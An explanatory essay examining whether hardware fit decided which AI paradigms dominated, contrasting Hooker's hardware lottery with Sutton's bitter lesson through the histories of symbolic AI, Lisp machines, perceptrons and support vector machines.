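# How hardware has decided which kinds of AI dominate, and what that predicts for alignment

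## What does it mean for hardware to decide which kind of AI wins?

Several very different methods have dominated artificial intelligence since the 1950s. Researchers once wrote rules by hand and now train very large neural networks, mostly on text. People usually explain each change by saying the new method was better. A rival explanation is that the new method won in large part because it happened to run well on the machines people could buy, and that a different method might have won on different machines. Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) gave this idea its name.

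The idea matters for AI alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, and being able to check that it does. Many ways of checking depend on how a model works inside. If chips largely determine which models developers can afford to build, then the chips now on sale or being planned are evidence about which models alignment researchers will have to deal with.

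### The methods and the vocabulary

A paradigm is a whole approach to building AI. A model's architecture is the set of computations it performs, their order, and the way information passes between them.

In symbolic methods, people write down knowledge as facts and logical rules, and a program applies the rules to draw conclusions. A medical program might have a rule linking fever and a stiff neck to meningitis.

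Kernel methods learn from examples instead. A kernel is a formula that scores how alike two examples are, and the program classifies a new example by its similarity to examples it already has. The best-known kernel method is the support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes.

Neural networks also learn from examples, but they pass each one through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and passes on a value that depends on the total. Most of this work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices), and much of the history depends on that fact.

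A recurrent network is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a sentence, one step at a time. It carries a running summary, called the hidden state, from each step to the next, so no step can start before the previous one has finished. For years the standard version was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. Most language models now use the transformer, a design from 2017. In a transformer, each position in a text draws information directly from the others through an operation called attention, so during training the computer can work on all the positions at once.

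Training sets a network's weights, and inference is running the finished model. Developers can often get better answers by using more computation during inference. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this inference-time scaling.

Computing work is usually measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a FLOP count is the same whatever chip does the work. This makes it useful to regulators but not very helpful for spotting a hardware lottery, because two methods can need the same number of operations and still take very different amounts of time. One reason is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. When bandwidth is too low, the arithmetic units sit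 idle while they wait for data.

A chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer. Interpretability is the study of what a model's internal activity represents and does. Both can be used to check a model's reasoning. The written reasoning can differ from the internal reasoning, and *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) scores them separately. For example, when a question requires combining two facts, a model may write out the intermediate step but internally retrieve the final answer directly from memory.

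### Hooker's lottery and Sutton's lesson

By Hooker's definition, an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available software and hardware, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Drawing on the first line of *Anna Karenina*, she adds that a single problem can cause failure, because success needs many things to go right. A good algorithm therefore fails on unsuitable machines, and people at the time can't tell it from a bad one.

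Machine learning researchers seldom think about this, she says, because they treat hardware as "a sunk cost to work around". This was rational because for decades chip makers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years (Moore's law), so ordinary processors soon overtook any specialised machine. Developing a new chip also typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years, and researchers who wrote algorithms could not influence the result.

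Then Moore's law faltered, and chip makers turned to specialised designs such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), which multiply matrices very efficiently. Mainstream neural networks benefited greatly, but Hooker worries that the more closely chips fit the accepted building blocks, the harder it becomes for researchers to try different ones.

A year before Hooker's essay, Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which programs learn by trial and error), drew another lesson from the same history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that general methods able to use more computation eventually win by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. He says researchers plan as if the supply of computation were fixed, so they build in human knowledge of chess, speech or vision. This helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a method based on search or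 learning overtakes theirs by using far more computation. For example, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. Sutton describes similar histories in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

The two essays agree on a good deal. Neither treats the history of AI as a contest of pure ideas, and in both, cheaper computation does much of the work. Asking directly in 2024 whether Sutton was right, Hooker granted that scaling up is the least risky way known to improve a model. Her objection was that the architecture sets how much each unit of computation buys, and also the ceiling on what scaling can reach. She listed small models that beat much larger ones: Aya 23, with 8 billion weights, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. (The comparison is looser than it looks,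 since a small model can train on far more text and so use more computation than its size suggests.)

Sutton and Hooker disagree about what "more computation" means. Sutton treats it as one quantity that gets cheaper, and thinks the winning method wins because of a general ability to use it. Hooker thinks cheap computation always comes in a particular form, lately matrix multiplication, and that the winner is whichever method fits that form. If the cheap chips of the 2010s had been good at something else, Sutton's account implies that the most scalable method should still have won, though perhaps later, while Hooker's implies that a different method might have won and that its victory would now seem inevitable.

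Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg, two researchers at Google DeepMind, write on the blog Computer Architecture Today that if Sutton is right, deep learning "won fair and square" by delivering results on big machines. They are uneasy with that conclusion because nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence reduces neatly to matrix multiplication, and current chips give an advantage only to ideas that do.

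Sutton's own evidence does not cleanly separate the two accounts. He notes that the 1997 chess program ran on "special hardware and software", so its success depended partly on fit to the machine. A method's ability to scale also depends partly on engineering. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) reports that smooth gains from scale appeared only after engineers had removed a series of bottlenecks, including those in data handling, parallel computing and numerical stability. Until someone does that work for a method, it will look unscalable even if it could scale.

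Chess also offers a case where a program with a larger network lost to one that made better use of the hardware. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) recounts how the developers of Stockfish, a conventional chess program, borrowed deep learning techniques from its rival Leela, which had learned the game by playing at enormous scale. They trained a network hundreds of times smaller than Leela's best and put it inside their own search program. Stockfish then beat Leela because its search was more efficient and better suited to the hardware. This result is hard to reconcile with reading the bitter lesson as "bigger networks win", but easier to reconcile with Sutton's own view, which counts search as one of the two methods that scale.

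Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede today's winner, large language models. In *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that these models use massive computation but also incorporate a lot of human knowledge.

### Impossible, dearer or locked out

"Hardware decided it" can mean at least three different things, and they call for different evidence.

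Hardware can make a method impossible. Charles Babbage designed a general programmable computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get components made precisely enough. In AI, hardware makes methods impossible less often than people claim. Hooker writes that training networks of many layers on ordinary processors "simply wasn't possible", but she also describes a 2012 Google project that trained a network to recognise cats on 16,000 processor cores. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. By 2012, at least, the obstacle to training such networks on ordinary processors was the cost.

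Much more often, hardware makes a method harder to run efficiently than its rival. Hooker's main example is the capsule network, a computer vision design whose units pass on small groups of numbers instead of single numbers, to record how the parts of an object fit together. Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, found that they could run its operations reasonably well on ordinary processors but had trouble on graphics chips (GPUs) and TPUs. Software for those chips depends on a small set of carefully tuned routines, none of which matched the capsule operations. The best workaround was to rebuild the operations from standard ones, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than the task required.

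Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023), in *The Grand Illusion*, tried to measure more broadly how much is lost when code moves between chips. They sampled more than 60 functions from each of three popular machine learning libraries and ran them on a GPU and a TPU. Of the PyTorch functions, 44% failed partly or completely on the TPU. Of those that could be timed on both chips, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. By contrast, 91.8% of the functions from JAX, a library designed with TPUs in mind, ran faster on the TPU. These timings come from short tests, so they may overstate the slowdown in a long training run. The tests also covered only existing functions on existing chips, which is presumably an easier case than a new idea that no chip maker has planned for.

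Hardware limits can change which design is best even within one family of models. *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs* (2026) reports a search over 1,942 language model designs, in which different limits favoured qualitatively different designs. The designs differed most in their use of mixture of experts, in which each piece of text passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks.

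Finally, hardware can attract investment that entrenches the winning kind of AI. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how this happened with the transformer, which trained efficiently on GPUs and so attracted more benchmarks, larger implementations, better tools and more money, until its prevalence could look like a theoretical necessity. Chip makers reinforce that lead because, as Hooker notes, a new chip pays for itself only if it stays in use for more than about three years, so they design for models that already have customers. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg point out that any alternative faces a circular problem, since people don't use it without support and it doesn't get support without users. People's skills become locked in the same way. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) extends the argument to software development, where training data, engineering habits and the tools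 built around current AI agents reinforce one another.

Unlike the other two, lock-in can outlast its cause. A small cost advantage in one decade may attract enough money and talent to keep a method ahead after the advantage has gone.

### The test, and why it is hard to run

For each historical case, we can ask whether the losing method caught up once the hardware limit was lifted. If it did, the limit had probably been holding it back. If it still trailed on machines that ran it well, part of the explanation must be the method itself or the lead its rival had built up.

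Hooker concedes that such questions are difficult to answer because there are few data points and "it is hard to model the counterfactual" of an idea's fate on different hardware. Her own example, the capsule network, illustrates the difficulty. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) examined 121 versions of the network and found faults unrelated to chips. The network should arrange its capsules into a different tree of parts and wholes for each image, but in practice the connections hardly changed from one image to the next. The training signal also faded on its way through the layers, which left many capsules permanently inactive. In one set of models with 16 capsules per layer, about six were still active by the fourth layer. So capsule networks, the best-known example of an idea held back by specialised chips, probably would not have scaled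 on more suitable ones either. A defender of Hooker can answer that researchers repair such faults when experiments are easy to run, which capsule experiments were not, and the available evidence doesn't settle the question.

Another approach is to retrain the old method on modern machines. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) did this with LSTMs and transformers. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. At a more demanding level it needed 29 times as much, and the paper extrapolates to a gap of about 77 times at the computing budgets of 2017. These figures count FLOP, not hours or dollars, so they do not depend on how well either design suits a GPU. The result is evidence that the LSTM lost for reasons beyond its fit to the chips.

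That evidence comes from models with under 30 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, so any conclusion about larger ones is extrapolation. The team also used a plain LSTM, common before transformers, and deliberately left out later improvements such as the xLSTM. That is the right choice for measuring past progress, but for this test it means comparing a design that most researchers had abandoned with one that thousands of them had spent years refining. In this experiment, however, those refinements made little difference to how the transformer scaled.

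If a method catches up once it has suitable machines, that is good evidence for Hooker's claim, provided nothing else, such as the supply of training data, changed at the same time. Failure to catch up is weaker evidence against the claim, because lock-in would produce the same result.

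## Did hardware keep symbolic AI on top until the late 1980s?

Symbolic AI dominated the field from about 1960 to the late 1980s. Hooker suspects that it lasted so long partly because it fitted the computers and programming languages of the time. She is right about the small programs that researchers wrote. But ordinary computers ran the larger ones badly, and by the 1980s symbolic researchers were building their own machines.

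### A million instructions a second

Computers in general became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990. But according to the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) throughout those decades. Budgets shrank and research groups multiplied, so as chips improved, laboratories bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. The PDP-10, which most of them used in the 1970s, ran at just under 1 MIPS. A Sun-3 workstation in the mid-1980s was about as fast, but it cost only about $10,000 and one person could have sole use of it.

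Memory was just as limited. According to *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a history of the AI companies of the 1980s, the computers at MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 used 18-bit addresses, which allow 262,144 memory locations, or about a megabyte.

A rule-based program fits easily into a machine like that. XCON, which worked out the parts needed for each order of a DEC computer, began with 480 rules. The processor handles one rule at a time and can ignore most of them. Lisp, the main language of American AI, stores facts and rules as lists of symbols joined by pointers. A program follows the pointers one after another, which a serial processor does well enough. In Prolog, which was also popular, the programmer states facts and rules and the language searches for a proof. A neural network, by contrast, has to read all its weights to produce one answer. An engineer commenting on *The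 perceptron controversy*, an online history, says this is why such networks were poorly suited to early computers, which saved money by running a small piece of program over and over.

Even so, a small network would have fitted in memory. *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2* (Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues) describes a network with 65,536 weights that cleaned up noisy images of letters. At one weight per location, it would fill a quarter of the memory that an 18-bit address can reach. Training took about 400 passes through 64 characters. At the paper's figure of 250,000 connections per second for a Sun-3, that would have taken roughly eight hours, assuming each stage of training took the same share of the time as on the CM-2. In the 1970s it would probably have occupied a PDP-10 for a night or so. But a whole laboratory shared that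 PDP-10, and getting a network to work takes more than one run.

The networks that later impressed people needed much more computation. Another commenter on the same history estimates that TD-Gammon, a celebrated backgammon program of the 1990s, took about 20 trillion operations to train. At 1 MIPS, training would have taken more than seven months even if every instruction had done useful arithmetic, though the commenter suggests that it was feasible in the 1960s. So researchers in the 1970s could have trained a toy network, but probably not one that would have changed anybody's mind.

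Moravec thinks the balance between hand-written and learned programs depends directly on computer speed. At 1 MIPS, he writes, the best results came from programs carefully written by hand. At 100 MIPS, a program can weigh so many possibilities, with so many adjustable numbers, that a learning procedure sets those numbers better than an overworked programmer. Software for reading printed text followed this pattern. The good programs of the late 1980s ran at about 10 MIPS and relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. Learning algorithms and collections of examples also improved in those years, so faster computers were not the only cause.

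Many leaders of the field thought they had enough computing power. Moravec recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser John McCarthy, the inventor of Lisp, believed existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI and that the field lacked the theory to build it. People who believed this had little reason to spend their budgets on faster machines.

### The perceptron dispute

The perceptron was the early rival to symbolic AI. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced this simple neural network in 1958 and then built a physical version, the Mark I. According to *Perceptron*, an online guide to the 1958 paper, the Mark I had 400 photocells and 512 "association units". It learned by adjusting the connections that had contributed to a wrong answer. The US Navy paid for the work and, according to a *New York Times* report reproduced by The Open University, expected a computer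 able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence".

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such networks cannot do. The best-known example is exclusive-or, where the network should output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs have weights *a* and *b*, and the network outputs 1 when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to more than a threshold *t*. The output must be 0 when both inputs are off, so *t* is at least zero. It must be 1 when either input is on alone, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. Their sum is then greater than 2*t*, and therefore greater than *t*, so no choice of weights and threshold can also give the required 0 when both inputs are on.

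A second layer of adjustable units removes the problem. But Rosenblatt's correction rule works only when it is clear which weights caused the error, and in 1969 neural network researchers had no practical way to train the earlier layers. Backpropagation, which trains them by passing the error backwards through the network, became widely known only in 1986. Minsky and Papert expected that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile.

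Computing power can't explain this part of the history. Even a machine a thousand times faster could not have found weights that let a single layer compute exclusive-or, because none exist. Faster machines might have helped indirectly, by letting people try more ways to train several layers. Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* quotes a historical account that lists the limits of the available electronics among the reasons early hopes were exaggerated.

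The sociologist Mikel Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) looks instead at who had power in the field. Researchers could have read the same theorems as a reason to work on deeper networks. In a later article, Olazaran argues that researchers came to see the theorems as a reason to abandon neural networks because symbolic AI had by then established its own institutions, with their own authority and control over resources. The military funded both camps, and a history column in *Communications of the ACM* notes that the Navy and Air Force supported Minsky's early work too. But symbolic AI probably received much more. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall* says that Olazaran quotes a Navy research official on how much more it got from the defence research agency ARPA.

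A weakness of Olazaran's approach is that he assumes from the outset that technical superiority cannot explain how a scientific controversy ends, since superiority is what is in dispute. A study that starts from this assumption was unlikely to conclude that the perceptron lost because of its mathematics.

His account explains much better why researchers neglected neural networks for nearly twenty years. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* counts seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, all by people with degrees from MIT or Stanford. The most widely adopted, by the director of MIT's AI laboratory, never mentioned neural networks. A major textbook of 1983 dismissed them in two sentences, on the grounds that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had succeeded. By then, this was partly because so few people were trying. The mathematics and the missing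 training method seem enough to explain why the perceptron failed in the 1960s, and the funding and the textbooks help explain why so few people looked for a solution. Slow computers made it harder for those few to prove the textbooks wrong.

### Machines built for Lisp

Lisp was convenient for programmers but ran slowly on ordinary computers. In a language such as Fortran, the programmer declares in advance whether a value is a whole number or a fraction, so the computer can use the right instruction straight away. In Lisp, each value carries a tag that records its type, and the tag is checked while the program runs. Before adding two numbers, a conventional processor had to check both tags and jump to the appropriate routine, so one addition could take five times as long.

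Richard Greenblatt, Tom Knight and a colleague at MIT had a prototype of a better machine by 1974. Its successors put the tag in a few extra bits of each memory word. The processor added the two values as though they were ordinary numbers and checked their tags at the same time. If the check failed, it discarded the answer and did the slower calculation. The hardware also sped up function calls, packed lists into about half the space, and helped with garbage collection, the automatic recovery of memory a program no longer needs.

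Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), began selling these computers in the early 1980s. LMI built its first ones by hand for $100,000 each and had sold only 23 by the end of 1983. Symbolics did far better, and Phillips estimates that it made between one and two thousand of its main model, the 3600. Texas Instruments and Xerox also entered the market, which reached $200 million in 1986, with Symbolics holding 58%. By 1988 there were perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines in the world.

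Workstations from Sun and others were cheaper than Lisp machines before they were faster. Knight, who had joined Symbolics, told Phillips that its machine was much better than the competing Sun but cost twice as much. Makers of general-purpose chips had far more customers and far larger research budgets, so each new generation of their processors narrowed the gap. Symbolics cut the price of its machine from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years. LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Symbolics began laying people off that year and filed for bankruptcy in 1993. By 1999 a DEC workstation could emulate a Symbolics machine in software at about the speed of the company's fastest chips.

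The order of events fits poorly with Hooker's thesis. Symbolic AI had already been dominant for about twenty years on computers that ran Lisp, its main language, badly. Specialised Lisp hardware came afterwards, because the field's dominance had brought the money and customers to support it.

Once Lisp machines existed, though, they did favor symbolic AI. Zhang and colleagues list the speed of neural network training on a dozen computers, and the Symbolics 3600 is the slowest, at 35,000 connections per second, a seventh of the speed of a Sun-3. A laboratory that had chosen Symbolics over Sun had paid more for a computer that was much slower at training neural networks.

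### Japan's Fifth Generation and the Connection Machine

Japan's government made a larger bet on logic. After a planning meeting in 1979, it launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year collaboration between government, universities and industry that began in the early 1980s. According to Brewminate, the plan was to build parallel machines for logical inference. Parallel hardware suits this work because a program searching for a proof has many possible chains of rules to try, and separate processors can try them at the same time.

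The project alarmed other governments. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who pioneered expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. Britain started its Alvey programme in response. The US defence research agency, by then called DARPA, began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. According to Communications of the ACM, the American programme was based on the assumption that existing approaches to expert systems, language and vision needed only better computers to be ready for large-scale use.

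DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its money towards numerical supercomputing, although its work on speech recognition went well. The Fifth Generation project also fell short of its goals. The studies that Phillips reviews attribute this to inflated expectations, the difficulty of setting up a new kind of research centre in Japan, and a lack of enthusiasm among researchers, none of which was a shortage of computing power.

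Hooker writes that the Fifth Generation project and the Connection Machine, an American parallel computer of the 1980s, both favoured languages such as Prolog and Lisp and were poorly suited to neural networks. She is right about why Daniel Hillis designed the Connection Machine. In *The Connection Machine*, Hillis (1981) wanted to speed up searches of semantic networks, which store knowledge as concepts joined by labelled links. AI programs of the day used a few hundred facts and already took minutes to make decisions that were needed in seconds. With a few million facts, Hillis wrote, they would take years. Serial processors therefore held back symbolic AI too, as soon as researchers tried to scale it up. Hillis proposed giving every concept and every link its own tiny processor.

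Hooker is wrong about neural networks, because the Connection Machine ran them very well. In *Network learning on the connection machine* (1987), Blelloch and Rosenberg used it to train a network that learned to pronounce English text. The machine could handle up to 16 million connections at nearly twice the speed of a Cray-2 supercomputer, and communication between processors limited its performance.

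Zhang and colleagues later reduced that problem. In their simplest version, each processor held one unit from every layer, along with the weights leading into it. It multiplied its current value by the matching weight, added the result to a running total, and passed the value to its neighbour. Communication then took only about a third of the time. From a test on a machine one-sixteenth the size, they extrapolated that a full machine with 65,536 processors would run at 180 million connections per second, against 50 million for a Cray X-MP and 250,000 for a Sun-3. They worked for the manufacturer, Thinking Machines, but even if the true speed was much lower, the Connection Machine would still have been among the fastest neural network computers of its day. Few researchers had access to one, though, and Thinking Machines filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

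### What recovered on faster machines

The computing power available to a single AI program began to rise around 1990, after a long stagnation. By Moravec's count, it reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. Lisp also now ran well on ordinary computers. If slow hardware had been holding expert systems back, they should have flourished.

Instead the industry declined. In 1986 forecasters had predicted an AI market of between $2 billion and $12 billion by 1990, but revenue was around $400 million. The main difficulty was the labour of writing and maintaining rules. Specialists had to interview experts, turn their answers into rules, test the rules, and revise them whenever the program made a mistake. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it employed 59 technical staff to look after its expert systems, and few companies could afford that.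 Faster processors don't reduce this work. Feigenbaum has always maintained that a program with a few hundred well-chosen rules can match a skilled professional, and a program that small hardly needs a fast machine.

Lisp itself had become a handicap by then. Companies kept their data in software written in other languages, and Phillips reports that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s went into regular use, partly because connecting them to that software took scarce and expensive Lisp programmers.

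Some of the technology came back, usually under another name. The company i2, which a former Texas Instruments AI researcher founded in 1988, sold software for planning factory production. Its founder said that tracing how one change affects a whole production process had been too expensive on earlier computers. In 1998 i2 took in $362 million, nearly as much as the AI industry had in 1990.

Search gained even more from faster machines. When Moravec's article appeared, the economist Robin Hanson asked him, in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, why not give supercomputers to a few people and fire the rest, if progress depends on the power of the typical researcher's computer. Computer chess had come close to trying this, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Chess therefore largely escaped the freeze,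 and the programs improved steadily from beginner level in 1956 to world champion in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Moravec estimated that Deep Blue was equivalent, at chess only, to a 3-million-MIPS machine. He credits the improvement partly to a handful of good ideas, but the number of move sequences that programs could explore had also grown ten-million-fold.

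Mathematics is a similar case, but without the special chips. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken almost five years. SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, went from small exercises in the 1960s to routine use in checking chip designs. Much of that progress came from better algorithms, so SAT solvers are weaker evidence about hardware than chess is.

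Hardware had therefore been holding back the part of symbolic AI that finds answers by search, and that part prospered once machines improved. Expert systems, which relied on people to supply the answers in advance, failed even though the machines ran them well. Lock-in is a poor explanation for their failure, because symbolic AI had just had most of the money, software and trained staff for a decade, and neural networks had no comparable lead in 1990.

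## Why did kernel methods lead in the 1990s and 2000s, and would more computing power have saved them?

After expert systems failed, the leading method for learning from examples for much of the 1990s and 2000s was a kernel method, the support vector machine (SVM). It lost that position after 2012, when neural networks running on graphics chips began to win contests in recognising photographs. Perhaps SVMs suited the small computers and datasets of their time but could not take advantage of larger ones. This explanation is easier to test than most because researchers have since run kernel methods on millions of examples.

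### The widest gap

An SVM treats each example as a point and separates two classes of points with a straight line. Usually many lines would work, so it picks the one with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest points on either side. Only those nearest points, called support vectors, determine where the line goes. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) gives a theoretical reason to expect good results on new examples. If the line separates the training examples without mistakes, the expected error rate on new ones is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. This bound does not depend on the number of measurements in each example.

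Most real classes need a curved boundary. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, got one by combining the margin with a kernel. Suppose an example *x* consists of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and we replace them with three, *x*₁², √2*x*₁*x*₂ and *x*₂². A flat boundary in these new coordinates can be an ellipse in the old ones. To find it, the training procedure needs only the dot product of each pair of examples in the new coordinates, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. For two examples *x* and *z*, this is *x*₁²*z*₁² + 2*x*₁*x*₂*z*₁*z*₂ + *x*₂²*z*₂², which equals (*x*₁*z*₁ + *x*₂*z*₂)², the square of the dot product of the original numbers. The kernel, *K*(*x*, *z*), is this squared dot product, which the computer can calculate without working out the new coordinates.

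This saves almost no computation when each example has only two numbers, but it saves a great deal with larger examples. Cortes and Vapnik classified 256-pixel images using polynomials of up to the seventh degree, which corresponds to about 10¹⁶ coordinates. The seventh-degree version misclassified 4.3% of digits from US mail and the third-degree version 4.4%, so the extra coordinates did not reduce accuracy. Another popular kernel, the Gaussian, equals 1 for identical examples and falls towards 0 as they move apart.

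Training gives each example *i* a weight *α*ᵢ. With classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, the SVM classifies a new example *x* by the sign of

Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*y*ᵢ*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*) − *b*

where *b* is a threshold. The weights are those that maximise

Σᵢ *α*ᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ *α*ᵢ*α*ⱼ*y*ᵢ*y*ⱼ*K*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

subject to two conditions: Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*y*ᵢ = 0, and every *α*ᵢ lies between 0 and a constant *C*. The upper limit *C* stops any single example from counting too much, so the method can tolerate a few examples on the wrong side of the boundary.

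This problem is convex, so a program that keeps improving its solution can't get stuck on one that is better than its neighbors but not the best overall. Two laboratories that use the same data, kernel and *C* will therefore get the same classifier, whereas neural networks that start from different random weights generally end up different.

### Training in 128 megabytes

The second sum runs over every pair of examples, so the full table of similarities has *n*² entries for *n* examples. With 60,000 examples and 4 bytes per entry, the table takes 14.4 GB of memory. The ImageNet contest had 1.2 million training photographs, for which the table would take about 5.8 TB. A good desktop computer of the late 1990s had perhaps 128 MB of memory. Platt (1998), in *Sequential Minimal Optimization*, calculated that the table would exceed 128 MB at about 4,000 examples, which implies 8 bytes per entry.

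Platt's algorithm, SMO, calculates similarities when it needs them instead of storing the whole table, so its memory use grows only in proportion to *n*. Programs could also cache part of the table to avoid calculating the same similarities again. SMO looks for an example whose weight breaks the conditions for the best solution, pairs it with a second example likely to allow a large improvement, and adjusts only those two weights. It has to change at least two at a time, because changing one alone would break the condition that Σᵢ *α*ᵢ*y*ᵢ = 0. A short formula gives the best new values for the pair, so the program needs no general-purpose optimisation software.

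Platt tested SMO on a 266 MHz Pentium II, predicting from census forms whether a household earned more than $50,000. With a Gaussian kernel and 11,221 examples, SMO took 13 minutes and the standard earlier method took more than three hours. With all 32,562 examples, SMO took a little over two hours, while the earlier method ran out of memory.

SMO helped much less with running time, which grew roughly as *n* to the power 2.1 on the census data. At that rate, training on 1.2 million census forms would have taken the same computer about 175 days, and photographs contain far more numbers than census forms.

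### Accuracy came before convenience

SVMs attracted people because they were accurate, even though they were hard to run at first, which suggests that hardware didn't put them in the lead. In 1998 Platt wrote that their use was "still limited to a small group of researchers", and suggested that this was because training was slow and the algorithms were hard for an ordinary engineer to implement. *Improvements to Platt's SMO Algorithm for SVM Classifier Design* attributes the excitement about SVMs to how well they performed on new data, and describes the fast, simple training programs as a recent addition. A 1998 tutorial by Burges already listed uses in recognising digits, objects, speakers and faces, in sorting text, and in detecting charmed quarks.

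Neural networks could also be trained on the computers and datasets of the time. On the mail digits, with 7,300 training examples, a five-layer network called LeNet1 had an error rate of 5.1%, and SVMs of second degree or higher had rates between 4.2% and 4.7%. On a larger set of 60,000 digits, an SVM reached 1.1%. The organisers of that comparison found the SVM's result remarkable because LeNet's designers had built in knowledge of how images are laid out, whereas the SVM would have done just as well if the pixels had been scrambled the same way in every image.

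Theory probably helped too. For the mail digits, Cortes and Vapnik calculated from the number of support vectors that no single-digit classifier should exceed 3% errors, and in the tests none exceeded 1.5%. (Strictly, the guarantee applies to averages and to data that the boundary separates perfectly, so this was a successful rule of thumb rather than a proof.)

Slow computers did favour SVMs indirectly, because neural networks needed more tuning. In *How to Scale Up Kernel Methods to Be As Good As Deep Neural Nets*, Lu, May and colleagues (2014) had two main settings to search for each kernel model, but they say that researchers commonly pick the best neural network from hundreds or thousands of candidates. If one training run takes a night, a few hundred candidates take most of a year. Small datasets also favoured SVMs. An *n*² method is practical when *n* is a few thousand, and a few thousand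 examples give a neural network little to learn good features from.

### Kernels on millions of examples

*Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (Rahimi and Recht, 2007) introduced a way to avoid the table. The method projects each example onto a random direction, shifts the result by a random amount and takes the cosine. Repeating this *D* times, with a new direction and shift each time, turns the example into a list of *D* numbers. If the directions come from the right probability distribution, the dot product of two such lists, suitably scaled, is close to the kernel score of the two examples. A fast linear method can then be trained on the lists. For 1.2 million examples and 5,000 random features, the lists take 24 GB, compared with 5.8 TB for the table.

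The largest gain came from a variant that replaces cosines with random grids. On 522,000 examples of forest cover, an exact SVM took 44 hours and had a 2.2% error rate. The grid version matched that error rate in 25 minutes. The cosine version took 71 minutes and had an 11.6% error rate, so the approximation could greatly reduce accuracy. Still, five years before neural networks won the ImageNet contest, kernel researchers had a method whose memory needs did not grow with the square of the number of examples.

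Lu and colleagues used random features to compare kernels with neural networks on speech recognition, and neither method had a clear advantage. They trained on about 7.5 million examples in each of two languages. In Cantonese, the best kernel model got 65.7% of characters wrong and the best network 66.3%. In Bengali, the network was slightly ahead, with 69.5% of words wrong against 70.0%. The error rates were high, presumably because each language had only 20 hours of training recordings.

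Both methods also ran well on the same graphics chip. A kernel model with 25,000 random features trained in under five hours, and a competitive four-layer network took about as long, plus 12 hours of preliminary training. These results weaken the hardware-lottery explanation for why neural networks overtook kernel methods. Both rely mostly on matrix multiplication, so the chips that revived neural networks could have helped kernel methods too.

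The results on images were less encouraging than the paper's title suggests. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, the best kernel model misclassified 42.2% of images even with four million random features. The best fully connected network did slightly worse, at 43.3%. But Lu and colleagues left out convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, because those networks have knowledge about images built into their design. They acknowledged that convolutional networks, which were winning the photograph contests, do much better on CIFAR-10.

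Even in speech recognition, kernel methods needed extra techniques to compete with neural networks. In *Kernel Approximation Methods for Speech Recognition*, May, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2017) found that networks often recognised speech better than kernel models with similar scores on the training objective, sometimes by a wide margin. They made the kernels comparable across four datasets by using a better rule for when to stop training, forcing the model's weights through a narrow linear layer, and selecting useful random features from a much larger pool. Selecting features this way is a modest form of feature learning, which ordinary kernels lack.

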